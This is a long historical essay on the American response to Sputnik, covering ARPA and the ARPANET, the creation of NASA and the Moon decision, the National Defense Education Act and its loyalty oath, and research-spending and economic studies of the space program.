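ARPA's work on detecting nuclear tests was more clearly connected with arms control, and it came from diplomacy rather than from Sputnik. ARPA took on the work only in 1959, after the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had begun negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. Defense Media Network lists test detection among the agency's first three tasks, but DARPA's *ARPA is born* lists solid rocket propellants instead, which fits the dates better because ARPA received the propellant work in June 1958.

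A test ban would be hard to accept if a country could cheat without being caught. Underground tests were the worst difficulty, because a small explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph. ARPA's Vela program developed satellites to watch for explosions in space and paid for research on telling underground explosions from earthquakes. It also supplied standard instruments to more than a hundred seismograph stations around the world. Geologists later used the stations' records to help establish that the Earth's surface is made of moving plates.

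In August 1963 the three countries signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The first Vela satellites, launched two months later, made the treaty easier to trust, though they came too late to have made it possible by themselves. Underground tests remained legal, partly because the two sides could not agree on how many inspections a ban would need.

York explained that such work ended up at ARPA because, when budgets shrank, the services cut whatever nobody in the service was passionate about, usually projects they had not invented. For the same reason, he gave ARPA the job of building up materials research at universities in 1959. ARPA was also early to support the laser. A small company had tried almost every office in Washington before it found people at ARPA who understood the idea and could pay for it.

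### The computing office and the ARPANET

Computing came to ARPA in much the same way. In 1961 the Air Force had a large spare computer, built as a backup for its air defense system, and a contractor that needed work. The Pentagon passed both to ARPA and assigned it to study command and control, meaning how commanders gather information and give orders. In October 1962 ARPA's director, Jack Ruina, hired J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who wanted people to work with computers directly instead of handing in punched cards and waiting for the results.

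Licklider's program became the Information Processing Techniques Office. He spent much of its money on time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once, and in 1963 he wrote to his researchers about linking their machines. Robert Taylor, who later ran the office, had three terminals for three distant computers that could not communicate with each other. In 1966 he persuaded the agency's director, Charles Herzfeld, to pay for a network. The ARPANET, from which the internet later grew, carried its first message in October 1969, from the University of California, Los Angeles, to the Stanford Research Institute.

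ARPA built the ARPANET to let researchers share scarce and expensive computers. Contrary to a popular story, its aim was not to build a network that could survive a nuclear attack. Paul Baran of RAND had studied networks for that purpose, and his ideas were useful to the ARPANET's designers.

Nobody at ARPA in 1958 intended any of this. The closest anyone came in the agency's first budget hearings was when York explained that missile defense would need a computer to tell warheads from decoys, and he had to tell the congressmen what a computer was. McElroy and Eisenhower expected the agency to produce weapons, but they intended it to be able to pay for research no service had asked for, and Licklider benefited from that freedom.

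Without the Sputnik crisis there would probably have been no ARPA in 1958, but the crisis mattered much less for the agency's computer network. The 1954 recommendation had led to nothing, and even after the launch McElroy needed the president's constant support to overcome opposition from the services. Someone would very likely have built a similar network without ARPA, though perhaps later and on a smaller scale, because the Navy and the Air Force were also funding computer science and researchers in Britain were independently designing such a network.

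ARPA's freedom to take up neglected problems also led it into Project AGILE, a secret program supporting the war in Vietnam. ARPA's deputy director, William Godel, proposed the program. AGILE tested chemical defoliants in Vietnam and grew into a major effort with field offices in several countries. By the early 1970s, ARPA had abandoned its research on fighting insurgencies after years of criticism in Congress and the Pentagon.

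## NASA and the road to the Moon program

ARPA was in charge of the country's satellites only until Eisenhower could decide who should run the space program permanently. James Killian had raised the question with him on 30 December 1957. According to Portree's NASA history, Killian wrote that many scientists had "deeply felt convictions" against putting the Pentagon in charge. They feared that space research would serve only military ends and that every American launch would look military. Killian suggested either a large space laboratory inside the Defense Department, modeled on the nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, or a bigger role for the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the government's civilian aviation research organization, which had about 8,000 employees.

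### Choosing a civilian agency

In February 1958 S. Paul Johnston, director of an institute of aeronautical scientists, compared four options for Killian's science committee. The table gives his assessment, except for the objection to NACA, which comes from Van Nimmen, Bruno and Rosholt (1976), *NASA Historical Data Book, 1958-1968*.

| Option | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| ARPA | It needed little new legislation | Military interests might outweigh science, and secrecy would hamper work with other countries |
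| Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the nuclear program | It had strong support in Congress | It had no experience in space and was busy with vital work |
| NACA | Space was a logical next step from aviation research | It had little experience of large projects or of managing contractors |
| An entirely new agency | | Creating it would take too long |

The committee recommended a new agency built around NACA, which avoided most of the delay. NACA's chairman, James Doolittle, sat on the committee, so NACA had an ally there. On 5 March Killian, Nelson Rockefeller and the budget director took the recommendation to Eisenhower, who approved it at once.

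As with Vanguard, Eisenhower wanted the space program to look peaceful, so he favored a civilian agency. But military space projects stayed at the Pentagon, including the spy satellites, which could remain secret there while the civilian agency published its results.

In late July 1958, after Congress had passed the law creating NASA, the Air Force asked ARPA for $106.6 million to put the first American in orbit by June 1960. *Birth of NASA*, part of a history of the first American crewed program, reports that ARPA's director refused, explaining that the president and his advisers saw no valid role for the military in crewed spaceflight.

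### The bargain in Congress

Eisenhower sent his bill to Congress in April 1958. Lyndon Johnson handled it in the Senate and John McCormack, the Democratic leader, in the House. According to *50 Years Ago* (2008), Johnson had treated space largely as a military matter until the scientists who testified at his hearings persuaded him that it also had scientific and commercial uses. On 15 May the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 3, which weighed 1,330 kilograms. Robert Hotz of *Aviation Week* hoped the launch would hurry the "Congressional nitpickers" along. The House passed its bill on 2 June and the Senate on 16 June, though hearings had begun a month before the launch.

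The main dispute was over who would set space policy. Eisenhower had proposed a weak advisory board of 17 members. The Senate wanted a strong policy board of seven, which Eisenhower thought would usurp his authority. On 7 July Johnson suggested that the president chair the board himself, and Eisenhower agreed. This made the board unlikely to overrule the president and gave Johnson a permanent space council in the White House.

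Congress also added a committee to pass information between NASA and the Pentagon, rules on patents, and a duty to cooperate with other countries. It changed the proposed "Agency" to an "Administration," which had higher status in Washington. Eisenhower signed the National Aeronautics and Space Act on 29 July. He passed over Hugh Dryden, NACA's respected director, and chose T. Keith Glennan to run NASA. Glennan was a Republican college president who had served on the Atomic Energy Commission. Dryden became his deputy.

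### What was new about NASA

On its first day, 1 October 1958, NASA was mostly NACA under another name. It had NACA's staff, NACA's five sites and a few projects from the armed services. Its later growth also came largely from transfers. The biggest was Wernher von Braun's rocket team. NASA asked the Army for about half of it in late 1958, secured the whole team a year later, and took over its 4,256 people in July 1960. These are the paid staff that Van Nimmen and colleagues report:

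| Date | Paid staff | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 1958 | 7,966 | NACA's last day |
| 31 December 1958 | 8,420 | Most of the Vanguard satellite team had joined |
| 31 December 1959 | 9,567 | |
| 31 December 1960 | 16,042 | Von Braun's team had joined |
| 31 December 1961 | 18,987 | Kennedy had announced the Moon program |

In December 1960 Glennan estimated that fewer than 2,000 of NASA's employees were net additions to the federal payroll.

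The Space Act allowed NASA to develop spacecraft, hire companies to build them, and fly them, whereas its predecessor, NACA, had mainly solved problems for the armed services and aircraft companies. By fiscal year 1962, NASA was spending 90 percent of its money on outside contractors. In 1965, about 411,000 people worked on NASA projects, including contractors' employees, and only 34,300 of them were on NASA's own staff.

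*NACA's Metamorphosis Begins*, from the same history as *Birth of NASA*, describes researchers at NACA's Ames laboratory in California who disliked the prospect of joining a space agency. They had come to Ames for the quiet and did not want to fight for appropriations or wrangle with contractors. Engineers at the Langley laboratory in Virginia were keener. In March 1958, before Congress had received the bill to create NASA, Maxime Faget and two colleagues proposed a simple, wingless, cone-shaped capsule that an existing missile could put into orbit. It would slow down with small rockets and land by parachute. Their work led to Project Mercury, the first American program to put people in space.

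The Pentagon at first received more government money for space than NASA did. The *Aeronautics and Space Report of the President* shows that in fiscal year 1959 the Pentagon received $490 million for space and NASA received $261 million. NASA's share first exceeded the Pentagon's in fiscal year 1961.

### Eisenhower declines the Moon

Scientific American cites NASA historian Erik Conway for the common view that the American misreading of Sputnik led to NASA and then to the first crewed flights to the Moon. The misreading did lead to NASA, but for more than three years after Sputnik the United States had no commitment to land anyone on the Moon, and Eisenhower did not want one.

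Eisenhower learned of NASA's lunar plans in May 1960, when the agency submitted a budget request. He asked George Kistiakowsky, who had succeeded Killian as his science adviser, what the plans would cost. That December, the President's Science Advisory Committee's *Report of the Ad Hoc Panel on Man-in-Space* (1960) estimated that orbiting a person would cost about $350 million and a flight around the Moon about $8 billion. A landing would take until about 1975 and cost another $26–38 billion.

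The panel made only a rough estimate of what a landing would cost. It assumed that a program's cost rises with the dry weight of its rocket, and that a Moon rocket would weigh about six times as much as Saturn, the largest rocket then in development. So it multiplied Saturn's costs by six, or by four for a lower estimate. The panel also concluded that science alone could not justify sending people into space, because instruments could do the work sooner and with less risk. It said the most compelling reason for the effort was the international political situation.

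Eisenhower discussed the report with the National Security Council on 20 December. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 470th NSC Meeting* records him saying that he wanted to avoid "a SPUTNIK complex," and that a man on the Moon was "sheer Buck Rogers fiction," a reference to the comic-strip spaceman. When Kistiakowsky compared the urge to explore space with the one that drove Columbus, Eisenhower replied that, like Queen Isabella, "we were hocking our jewels." He thought he could use $1 billion better elsewhere in the Cold War. Glennan did not argue for the landing either, and expected the urge to put people in space to fade as instruments produced solid results.

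However, Eisenhower had not stayed out of the race entirely. He funded Mercury, and the panel said its schedule was tight mainly because of the political wish to be first, or at least a close second, to orbit a person. He also kept funding Saturn. The panel warned that a crewed Saturn program implied a Moon landing, because that would be its first really big achievement.

### Kennedy chooses it

Kennedy took office without a Moon program in mind. In his inaugural address he proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union explore the stars together, and a White House group began looking for joint projects. James Webb, his new head of NASA, later recalled in the foreword to *An Administrative History of NASA, 1958-1963* (Rosholt, 1966) that scientists were then questioning the merit of crewed flight, including Project Mercury.

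On 12 April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space. A week later, Cuban forces defeated an American-backed invasion at the Bay of Pigs. On 20 April Kennedy asked Johnson, now his vice president, to review the space program. Johnson replied eight days later with a memorandum drafted by the executive secretary of the space council, a body Johnson had persuaded Eisenhower to accept in 1958. The memorandum, reprinted in the NASA document collection *Exploring the Unknown*, named a Moon landing, by 1966 or 1967, as the first dramatic project in which the United States could beat the Soviet Union.

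Choosing a Moon landing made sense as a way to win a race. The Soviet Union was ahead because it had a more powerful rocket, but neither country had one that could land people on the Moon and bring them back. Both would have to build a much bigger rocket, so the Soviet lead would count for less. Kennedy announced the goal to Congress on 25 May. The timing suggests that he also wanted to recover from the Bay of Pigs, but the two setbacks came so close together that nobody can say how much each one influenced his decision.

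The historian John Logsdon calls this "a 'Gagarin moment' rather than a 'Sputnik moment'" in *John F. Kennedy's Space Legacy and Its Lessons for Today* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2011). The budgets largely support him. In the table, the amounts Congress granted come from the president's space report, and NASA's spending comes from *The Budget for Fiscal Year 2000, Historical Tables*. For 1959 to 1961, the shares of federal spending come from *Budget of NASA*, a copy of a Wikipedia article. For later years, they come from the U.S. Government Printing Office's *Historical Tables*. Fiscal years then began in July, so fiscal 1962 was the first to begin after Kennedy's speech.

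| Fiscal year | Congress granted ($ million) | NASA spent ($ million) | Share of federal spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 331 | | 0.2% |
| 1960 | 524 | | 0.4% |
| 1961 | 964 | | 0.8% |
| 1962 | 1,825 | 1,257 | 1.2% |
| 1963 | 3,673 | 2,552 | 2.3% |
| 1964 | 5,100 | 4,171 | 3.5% |
| 1965 | 5,250 | 5,092 | 4.3% |
| 1966 | 5,175 | 5,933 | 4.4% |

Eisenhower's plan for NASA in fiscal 1962 was $1,159 million, about a fifth more than the previous year's budget. Congress instead appropriated 89 percent more than the previous year, then doubled that amount for fiscal 1963. Spending peaked a year after appropriations did because NASA paid many of its bills later.

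The earlier American reaction was stronger than Logsdon's phrase "relatively muted" suggests. NASA's budget nearly tripled between fiscal 1959 and 1961, and the Pentagon's space budget rose by two-thirds. Both budgets started small, but the increases paid for things that Apollo, the Moon program, could not have done without. By 1961 the country had an agency able to manage big contracts, a crewed program close to its first flight, and von Braun's team at work on Saturn.

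Sputnik had also led people to treat space achievements as a test of national strength. Kistiakowsky complained to the council in December 1960 that Soviet propaganda had made such achievements seem an accurate measure of a country's whole scientific potential. This belief made Gagarin's flight much harder for a president to ignore.

The idea of going to the Moon predated Sputnik. Logsdon found in an earlier study that people planning crewed spaceflight in the 1950s already agreed that a landing was the best goal. Sputnik made Apollo possible but not likely. Eisenhower had lived through the Sputnik shock and had both NASA and the plans, but he still declined to approve a landing. Approval came only after another Soviet first and a change of president.

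### Offers to share space

Both presidents also proposed cooperation. On 12 January 1958 Eisenhower wrote to the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, that keeping space peaceful was "the most important problem which faces the world today." He asked whether the two countries could stop making weapons that would travel through space. The ban would have covered ICBMs, the one weapon in which the Soviets seemed to lead, but not American bombers or their overseas bases. The Soviet government replied that any ban should come with the closing of foreign bases, which the United States would not accept.

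In December 1958 the United Nations created a committee on the peaceful uses of outer space. The Soviet Union boycotted it, complaining that the United States and its allies had too many seats. A permanent committee followed a year later, but arguments over how to run it kept it from meeting until November 1961. It later did useful legal work, including on the 1967 treaty that bans nuclear weapons in orbit. But the United States and the Soviet Union could obey all the rules about weapons and still compete for prestige by racing to the Moon.

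Kennedy tried to cooperate with the Soviets while competing with them. On the day of his Moon speech, he told advisers to offer the Soviets "a range of choices" for working together, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *How the US and the Soviet Union Made Unsuccessful Attempts to Collaborate* (2025). Less than two weeks later, at a summit in Vienna, he suggested to Khrushchev that they go to the Moon together, but Khrushchev did not take up the offer. In a talk reported by Seattle Astronomy (2015), Logsdon said that Khrushchev had shown some interest, but that his advisers feared a joint program would reveal that the Soviet Union had no rocket that could carry a crew to the Moon.

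By 1963 Kennedy had better reasons to try again to cooperate with the Soviet Union in space. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, and they had just signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests. Apollo was also becoming a political burden. Eisenhower called the race "nuts," leading scientists wanted the money for other things, and Congress cut NASA's budget by 10 percent. On 20 September Kennedy asked the United Nations why the first flight to the Moon should be "a matter of national competition," and proposed a joint expedition.

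Kennedy's offer of a joint Moon landing angered some of his supporters in Congress, according to The Space Review's *Rolling the dice on Apollo*. Aviation Week's *The U.S.-Russian Moon Landing That Never Happened (1963)* quotes Hotz, who called the speech an "extraordinary feat of political contortion" and warned that it was eroding support for the program. His warning was reasonable, because Kennedy had promoted Apollo as a way to beat the Soviet Union, and many people who had backed it for that reason saw little use in a shared flight. Congress soon required NASA to get its consent before spending money on a joint landing.

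Kennedy was serious enough about cooperating with the Soviet Union to order Webb on 12 November to take charge of planning for it. Ten days later he was assassinated, and Apollo became his memorial, which made the program very hard to change. According to Logsdon, the Soviet Union had no program to land people on the Moon while Kennedy was alive and decided to start one only in 1964, so the United States had no competitor for the first three years of the race.

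## The National Defense Education Act

Eisenhower signed the National Defense Education Act on 2 September 1958, five weeks after the law that created NASA. The education act provided federal money for student loans, school laboratories, language teaching, graduate study and guidance counselors. Some educators and members of Congress had wanted federal aid to education for years, for reasons mostly unrelated to Sputnik. The satellite gave them a way to get such aid through the House of Representatives.

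### Why earlier bills failed

States and towns ran American public schools and paid most of their costs. The federal government had sometimes helped pay for specific programs, such as vocational training from 1917. After the Second World War, the baby boom overcrowded classrooms, and the National Education Association, the teachers' lobby, wanted federal money for buildings and salaries. Eisenhower supported aid for buildings, and in his *Special Message to the Congress on Education* (1956) he asked Congress to act on the classroom shortage.

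Stewart McClure, chief clerk of the Senate committee that handled education, recalled in an interview for the Senate Historical Office's *The National Defense Education Act* (1983) that the Senate repeatedly passed school bills, sometimes by two to one, but all of them failed in the House. He blamed the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main business lobby, which he said fought every bill with its own three Rs, "Reds, race, and religion."

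"Reds" meant the charge that federal aid was socialism and would let Washington control local schools. Race came up because Adam Clayton Powell, a Black congressman from New York, would propose an amendment against discrimination, and southern members would not vote for a bill that included it. Religion divided Catholics, who wanted a share of the aid for church schools, from Protestants who opposed giving those schools any. McClure despised the Chamber and probably exaggerated its power, but *The Public Policy Roots of Women's Increasing College Degree Attainment* (Rose, 2016) cites historians who describe the same three obstacles.

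### What was ready in October 1957

Representative Carl Elliott of Alabama had grown up on a tenant farm and arrived at the University of Alabama with $2.38. He went to Congress to create scholarships for students like himself, but his bills made no progress. When Sputnik was launched, he was already holding hearings on student aid. In WHYY's *Why Sputnik's signal still reverberates in U.S. classrooms*, his aide Mary Jolley recalls him saying, "This is our chance to do something."

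McClure had the same idea in Washington. He wrote a memorandum to his committee's chairman, Senator Lister Hill of Alabama, who was in Europe, and had Hill's secretary put it on top of the messages waiting for him. He says Hill called the staff over within ten minutes of reaching his office. McClure was proud of having been first but admitted that someone else would probably have had the idea within a week.

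The National Defense Education Act began as a new bill, although many of the ideas in it were old. Stewart McClure remembered his colleagues spending weeks asking chemists, physicists, engineers and language teachers what they needed, and then meeting Elliott in Montgomery, Alabama, to draft the main points. *Stewart E. McClure*, a short official biography from the U.S. Senate, oversimplifies this by saying that he proposed repackaging a bill already under consideration.

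Eisenhower's officials also produced a bill, and McClure thought it was similar because they had talked to the same people after Sputnik. But Johanningmeier (2012), in *Knowledgeable Human Capital and Education in the Eisenhower Administration*, shows that they had been working on the subject since 1953, when the president set up a committee on the supply of scientists and engineers. Its chairman, Arthur Flemming, was secretary of health, education and welfare by the time the bill reached the House floor. Another presidential committee had reported on colleges in July 1957, and its findings supplied part of the case for the new law.

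### The word "defense"

McClure also claimed credit for the bill's "God-awful title." He thought education had nothing to do with defending the country, but he asked, "How could you attack it?" The title let Hill's committee call witnesses such as Edward Teller, the physicist known for the hydrogen bomb, whom members could cite when opponents spoke of socialism.

The bill's design probably mattered as much as its name. It offered no general aid for buildings or salaries and directed much of its money to individual students or particular subjects. Hill and Elliott had both signed the Southern Manifesto, a 1956 protest against the Supreme Court's ruling on school segregation, so white southerners had little reason to suspect them of trying to integrate schools. According to Rose, they also assured Powell, civil rights leaders and Catholics that the aid would not discriminate. The wording was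 vague enough for all these groups to accept.

Public opinion also helped. In January 1958, Gallup found 77 percent of Americans in favor of federal loans for college students and 15 percent against. Most people in Claude Robinson's survey had also blamed science education for the country's lag in missiles. Without similar polls from before Sputnik, it is hard to say how much of this support was new.

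### How the scholarships were lost

In January 1958, Eisenhower asked for 10,000 scholarships a year as part of a four-year plan. The newspaper report *New Budget Totals 73.9 Billion* put the plan's cost at $1 billion. The House Committee on Education and Labor's report on Elliott's bill, *National Defense Education Act of 1958* (1958), raised the number of scholarships to about 23,000 and added a loan program. In his *Letter to Representative Wainwright of New York* (1958), Eisenhower accepted the loans but said they should reduce the need for scholarships. He also wanted to pay scholarship money only to students who needed it.

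Three Republicans on the committee, Ralph Gwinn, Clare Hoffman and Donald Nicholson, opposed the whole bill. They cited the head of the National Merit Scholarship program, who had checked on 15,000 of the country's best students and found that about 97 percent of the top half and 95 percent of the rest were in college. This was a strong argument against scholarships, because the bill offered them only to the top 3 percent of high school students, but a much weaker one against loans, which any needy student could apply for.

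The full House removed the scholarships, which some members called socialism. McClure described this as a clever ploy by Elliott to draw the bill's opponents into a fight over one part of it and then let them win. Elliott may have used the defeat well, but he had come to Congress for scholarships, and WHYY calls losing them his biggest compromise.

Congress dropped the scholarships in the committee's bill and expanded the loans that the bill also contained. The committee's figures imply about $220 million of federal money for loans over four years, and the final act authorized $295 million. It is therefore only partly true that Congress turned the scholarships into loans.

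### What the act paid for

The loan figures below come from the *National Defense Education Act of 1958* as Congress passed it. The other figures come from the House committee's report, and Congress later changed some details.

| Purpose | Federal money | How it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Student loans | $47.5 million in the first year, rising to $90 million in the fourth | Colleges added a share of their own and lent students up to $1,000 a year at low interest |
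| Science, mathematics and languages in schools | $65 million a year | States usually paid half the cost of equipment, small remodeling jobs and expert supervisors |
| Guidance and testing | $21 million a year | States tested students to find able ones and hired counselors; colleges trained the counselors |
| Graduate fellowships | 1,000 new fellows in the first year, then 1,500 a year | Fellows got $2,000 to $2,400 a year for up to three years, and universities got money to start or expand programs |

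The act also paid for language teacher training, centers to teach languages such as Chinese, Arabic and Hindi, and research on educational television. The Hechinger Report's *Important dates in U.S. science education history* puts the total at $887 million.

The committee easily found shortages. Only 60 high schools had electronic equipment for practicing a foreign language, and more than half taught no modern language at all. Only two states employed a full-time supervisor for mathematics. Schools had the equivalent of about 11,000 full-time counselors, and the committee thought they needed 15,000 more.

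The committee blamed most of the missing equipment on rising enrollment, which had forced school districts to spend their money on buildings and teachers. The fellowships were also a response to the baby boom, because colleges would need many more professors when those children grew up. In the act's first year, according to the National Science Foundation (1959), 28 percent of the fellows studied physical science or mathematics and 18 percent studied biology, so more than half were in other fields.

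The three dissenters argued that schools had enough money but wasted it on courses in "date behavior," beauty care and square dancing. They quoted Elbert Little, director of a project to improve physics teaching, who said that teachers and students could build all the essential equipment out of cheap materials. They also doubted that the country was short of engineers. Engineering enrollment had risen by nearly 80 percent between 1951 and 1957, and economists had found that engineers' pay was falling behind other workers' over the long run, which should not happen in a lasting shortage.

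Some schools did need the money. Shirley Malcom, who later earned a doctorate in ecology, was at a segregated Black school in Birmingham, Alabama, when Sputnik was launched. She told WHYY that after the act passed, empty laboratories received supplies and "we had real science being taught." Her school stayed segregated, and southern members of Congress had been able to vote for the bill because it let schools receive aid without desegregating.

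In *Statement by the President Upon Signing the National Defense Education Act* (1958), Eisenhower called the act "an emergency undertaking to be terminated after four years." Congress kept renewing it instead. *Public Law 88-665* (1964) authorized $163.3 million for student loans in fiscal 1965, rising to $195 million in 1968. The loan program survived for decades under other names.

McClure said the act ended the opposition to federal aid for education. But he also said no education bill passed while Kennedy was president, and the argument over church schools went on. Congress approved large-scale aid to schools only in 1965, after McClure and a colleague helped find another way around the dispute by basing the money on the number of poor children in a district. The 1958 act gave Congress a precedent for federal aid, but general aid still needed its own compromise and a president, Lyndon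 Johnson, who could push it through.

### The loyalty oath

Late in the bill's passage, the Senate added a requirement that students who took the money swear allegiance to the United States and sign an affidavit saying that they did not believe in, belong to or support any organization that taught the violent or illegal overthrow of the government.

The Harvard Crimson attributed the provision to Senator Karl Mundt of South Dakota. McClure blamed a Republican staff member who hoped to impress Barry Goldwater, soon to be the committee's senior Republican. McClure said Hill agreed to it at the end of a long session, thinking he could get rid of it later. Mundt and the staff member may both have had a part in it, but the Crimson's account dates from the time, while McClure was speaking 25 years later.

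Most objections were to the affidavit, because it asked about beliefs. Harvard at first accepted the loans under protest, then withdrew in November 1959. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Corporation Vote Rejects NDEA Student Loan* (1959), Harvard objected that the affidavit singled out students, and the neediest students in particular, and would not stop the people it was meant to catch. A dean at Brandeis University pointed out to Hill that farmers and businesses received federal aid without proving their loyalty, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center.

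Yale, Princeton, Amherst, Swarthmore and Reed also withdrew. Vassar College's *March 18, 1960* (1960) says that 153 colleges had withdrawn by 1962, but that figure probably counts those that protested. By another count, 32 refused the loans and 166 took part under protest.

Kennedy, then a senator, sponsored a bill to repeal the affidavit in 1959. McClure remembered him insisting on a committee vote that same day, before anyone had counted votes, and Hill murmuring that the Senate would send the bill back, which it did. Kennedy signed the repeal as president on 16 October 1962, though McClure thought it had come in time to help his presidential campaign. The Harvard Crimson's *House Repeals NDEA Affidavit* (1962) reported that students still had to take the oath, and that the new law made it a crime for a member of a subversive organization to apply for and receive a loan. The repeal also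 covered the National Science Foundation, which had required such affidavits since 1950, according to Physics Today's *Loyalty Affidavit* (1962).

### The National Science Foundation

The National Science Foundation, the federal agency that funds research and science teaching, gained even more quickly from Sputnik. Congress gave it $134 million for fiscal 1959, nearly $100 million more than the year before. Its spending on basic research rose from about $25 million to almost $65 million, and it spent another $64.4 million on training scientists and science teachers. This money was separate from the National Defense Education Act's funding, though people often combine the two.

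The foundation also paid scientists to rewrite school courses. The first big project was the Physical Science Study Committee, the physics group that Elbert Little directed. The committee existed before the satellite launch, and *Sputnik*, an article in the *Journal of Young Investigators*, reports that the foundation increased the committee's funding immediately afterward. Similar projects followed in biology, chemistry and mathematics, and by the early 1960s in the social sciences. University scholars ran hundreds of summer seminars to show teachers how to use the new materials. Education Week (1999) puts the cost of curricula and teacher training at $500 million over 20 years, and says that schools used some of the science courses widely and still used versions of them in the 1990s.

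### What the evaluations found

In 2005 the White House science office asked the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a federally funded research center, what the act had achieved. In *The National Defense Education Act of 1958*, Flattau, Bracken and colleagues (2005) used existing statistics and historical texts to study four of the act's ten titles, covering loans, school equipment and teaching, fellowships, and guidance. They concluded that these titles "contributed to general upward trends" while they were in force and helped students from a wider range of incomes attend and finish college.

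The act's effect is hard to isolate because the trends were already upward. According to a Senate history page reposted by Time.Graphics, the number of college students grew from 3.6 million in 1960 to 7.5 million in 1970, and many of them could attend only because of the act's loans. But in July 1958, before there were any loans, the House committee expected enrollment to double by 1970 from about 3 million. The growth it forecast accounts for most of the increase. The act may have caused some of the rest, but so may rising incomes, student deferments from the Vietnam draft, and the larger student aid program that Congress created in 1965.

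To separate the act's effect from these others, researchers would need to compare similar students who did and did not have access to its loans. Harvard, Yale and Vassar refused to take part, but they were too rich and selective to be compared with other colleges. The equipment grants are just as hard to judge, because every state could apply for them.

Rose argues that the 1958 act and the Higher Education Act of 1965 helped women overtake men in earning bachelor's degrees, because both acts offered aid to men and women on equal terms. Aid from the GI Bill, the earlier program for veterans, had gone overwhelmingly to men. In 1958 an education researcher estimated that, among the top quarter of high school graduates, three-quarters of the boys but only three-fifths of the girls went on to college.

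Rose bases her argument on historical case studies of the two laws. The case studies are good evidence that women could get the loans and that Congress had not planned the act as a measure for women. They cannot show how many women graduated because of the act, and the number of women earning degrees had already been rising steadily through the 1950s, before the first loan.

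## Overreaction or productive investment

The National Defense Education Act cost little compared with the rest of the American reaction to Sputnik. Its $887 million over four years was less than the government spent on research and development in an average month of fiscal 1964. The figures below come from the Office of Management and Budget's *Summary of Outlays for the Conduct of Research and Development* and are in billions of constant 2000 dollars. Fiscal 1957 ended three months before the launch of Sputnik 1.

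| Fiscal year | Defense | Nondefense | Total | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 4.6 | 1.1 | 5.7 | 0.3% |
| 1953 | 8.5 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 0.5% |
| 1956 | 9.9 | 2.2 | 12.2 | 0.5% |
| 1957 | 10.8 | 2.9 | 13.7 | 0.6% |
| 1958 | 12.0 | 3.6 | 15.6 | 0.7% |
| 1959 | 25.9 | 4.9 | 30.8 | 1.3% |
| 1961 | 32.5 | 8.8 | 41.2 | 1.7% |
| 1964 | 35.6 | 26.9 | 62.5 | 2.2% |
| 1977 | 25.7 | 25.0 | 50.7 | 1.1% |

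Research spending rose fivefold between 1956 and 1964, but Sputnik does not account for all of the increase. Budgets had been growing by about 12 percent a year since 1949, and by about 8 percent a year since 1953. At those rates they would have reached between $23 billion and $30 billion by 1964, so the actual figure was at least double either projection.

The jump in 1959 is also suspicious. The Office of Management and Budget's *Composition of Outlays for the Conduct of Research and Development* shows the Defense Department's research spending rising from $2.2 billion to $5.0 billion in a single year. Part of the increase probably came from a change in what the government counted as research. A separate series, the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *U.S. R&D expenditures, by source of funds and performing sector*, already shows federal research at $2.8 billion in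 1953, about 50% more than the budget table gives for that year.

1959 is a safer starting point. Real spending doubled again over the next five years, growing about 15 percent a year. NASA accounted for about half of that increase, and most of NASA's growth came after Kennedy's Moon speech in 1961. Much of the increase was therefore a reaction to Gagarin's flight and not directly to Sputnik.

### Three meanings of "overreaction"

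People who call the American response to Sputnik an overreaction may be making any of three separate claims: that Americans misjudged the threat, that the benefits did not justify the spending, or that the country would have done the useful parts anyway. A weather satellite is equally useful whether the Soviet Union has four missiles or 500, so spending prompted by a false alarm can still produce something useful. The Atlas missile may have been worth its cost, but it was already under way before Sputnik.

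Americans were right that the Soviet Union had a very powerful rocket, but they badly misjudged how many ICBMs it would build. It is harder to say whether the spending was worthwhile, and economists have only recently tried to measure this carefully. Shawn Kantor, an economist at Florida State University, told Astronomy magazine that the space race was "just now becoming economic history."

### What NASA's contracts did for manufacturing

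*Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley 2025), published in the *American Economic Review*, estimates how NASA's research spending affected American manufacturing. Kantor and Whalley could not simply compare places that got NASA money with places that didn't, because NASA was in a hurry and hired firms that were already good at the work. Those firms might have grown quickly without a Moon program.

Kantor and Whalley used the Soviet program to define space technology. They took scientific terms from the CIA's regular estimates of Soviet space activity, now declassified, and searched for them in American patents from before 1958. If an industry's patents in a county matched well, its firms had been working on technologies needed for spaceflight before the Moon race began. The Soviet Union did not share technology with the United States, so its choices reflected what spaceflight required rather than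 where American firms were strong.

Kantor and Whalley (2023), in the draft version of *Moonshot*, describe the comparison in detail. The sample has 86 urban counties and 19 industries, with manufacturing data from 1947 to 1992. Two of the industries, transportation equipment (which includes aircraft) and electronics, received nearly 90 percent of the money NASA paid to manufacturing contractors, so these are the "space industries." An industry in a county counts as highly capable if its patents match the CIA documents better than the median. The estimate is then

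effect = (S_high − S_low) − (O_high − O_low)

where S is the growth of space industries after 1958, O is the growth of other industries, and "high" and "low" refer to capability. Comparing high with low removes whatever was happening to aircraft and electronics firms everywhere. Subtracting the same gap for other industries removes any general advantage of having such patents. The method only works if the highly capable space industries would otherwise have kept pace with the rest. Before 1958 they had done so, and the results barely changed when the economists controlled for military spending and patents.

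In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), Kantor put the favored industries' extra growth at 35 to 50 percent in employment, capital and value added (the value of a firm's output minus the materials it buys). Other industries in the same county had no measurable gains, and neither did neighboring counties. The favored firms produced more because they had more workers and machines, not because they became more productive.

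A new technology can take decades to produce benefits, so the economists also looked at the years from 1973 to 1992. They found that the effects in the late 1980s were not much larger than in the 1960s.

"Moonshot: Public R&D and Growth" estimates a fiscal multiplier of about 0.3, meaning that each dollar NASA spent raised output by about 30 cents. A multiplier this small is compatible with growth of up to 50 percent in the favored industries because NASA spent so much. A multiplier below one usually means that government orders took workers and machines away from other production. Florida State University's announcement of the research compares the figure with 0.6 to 0.8 for government spending in general. By that standard, the Moon program stimulated the economy less per dollar than ordinary spending.

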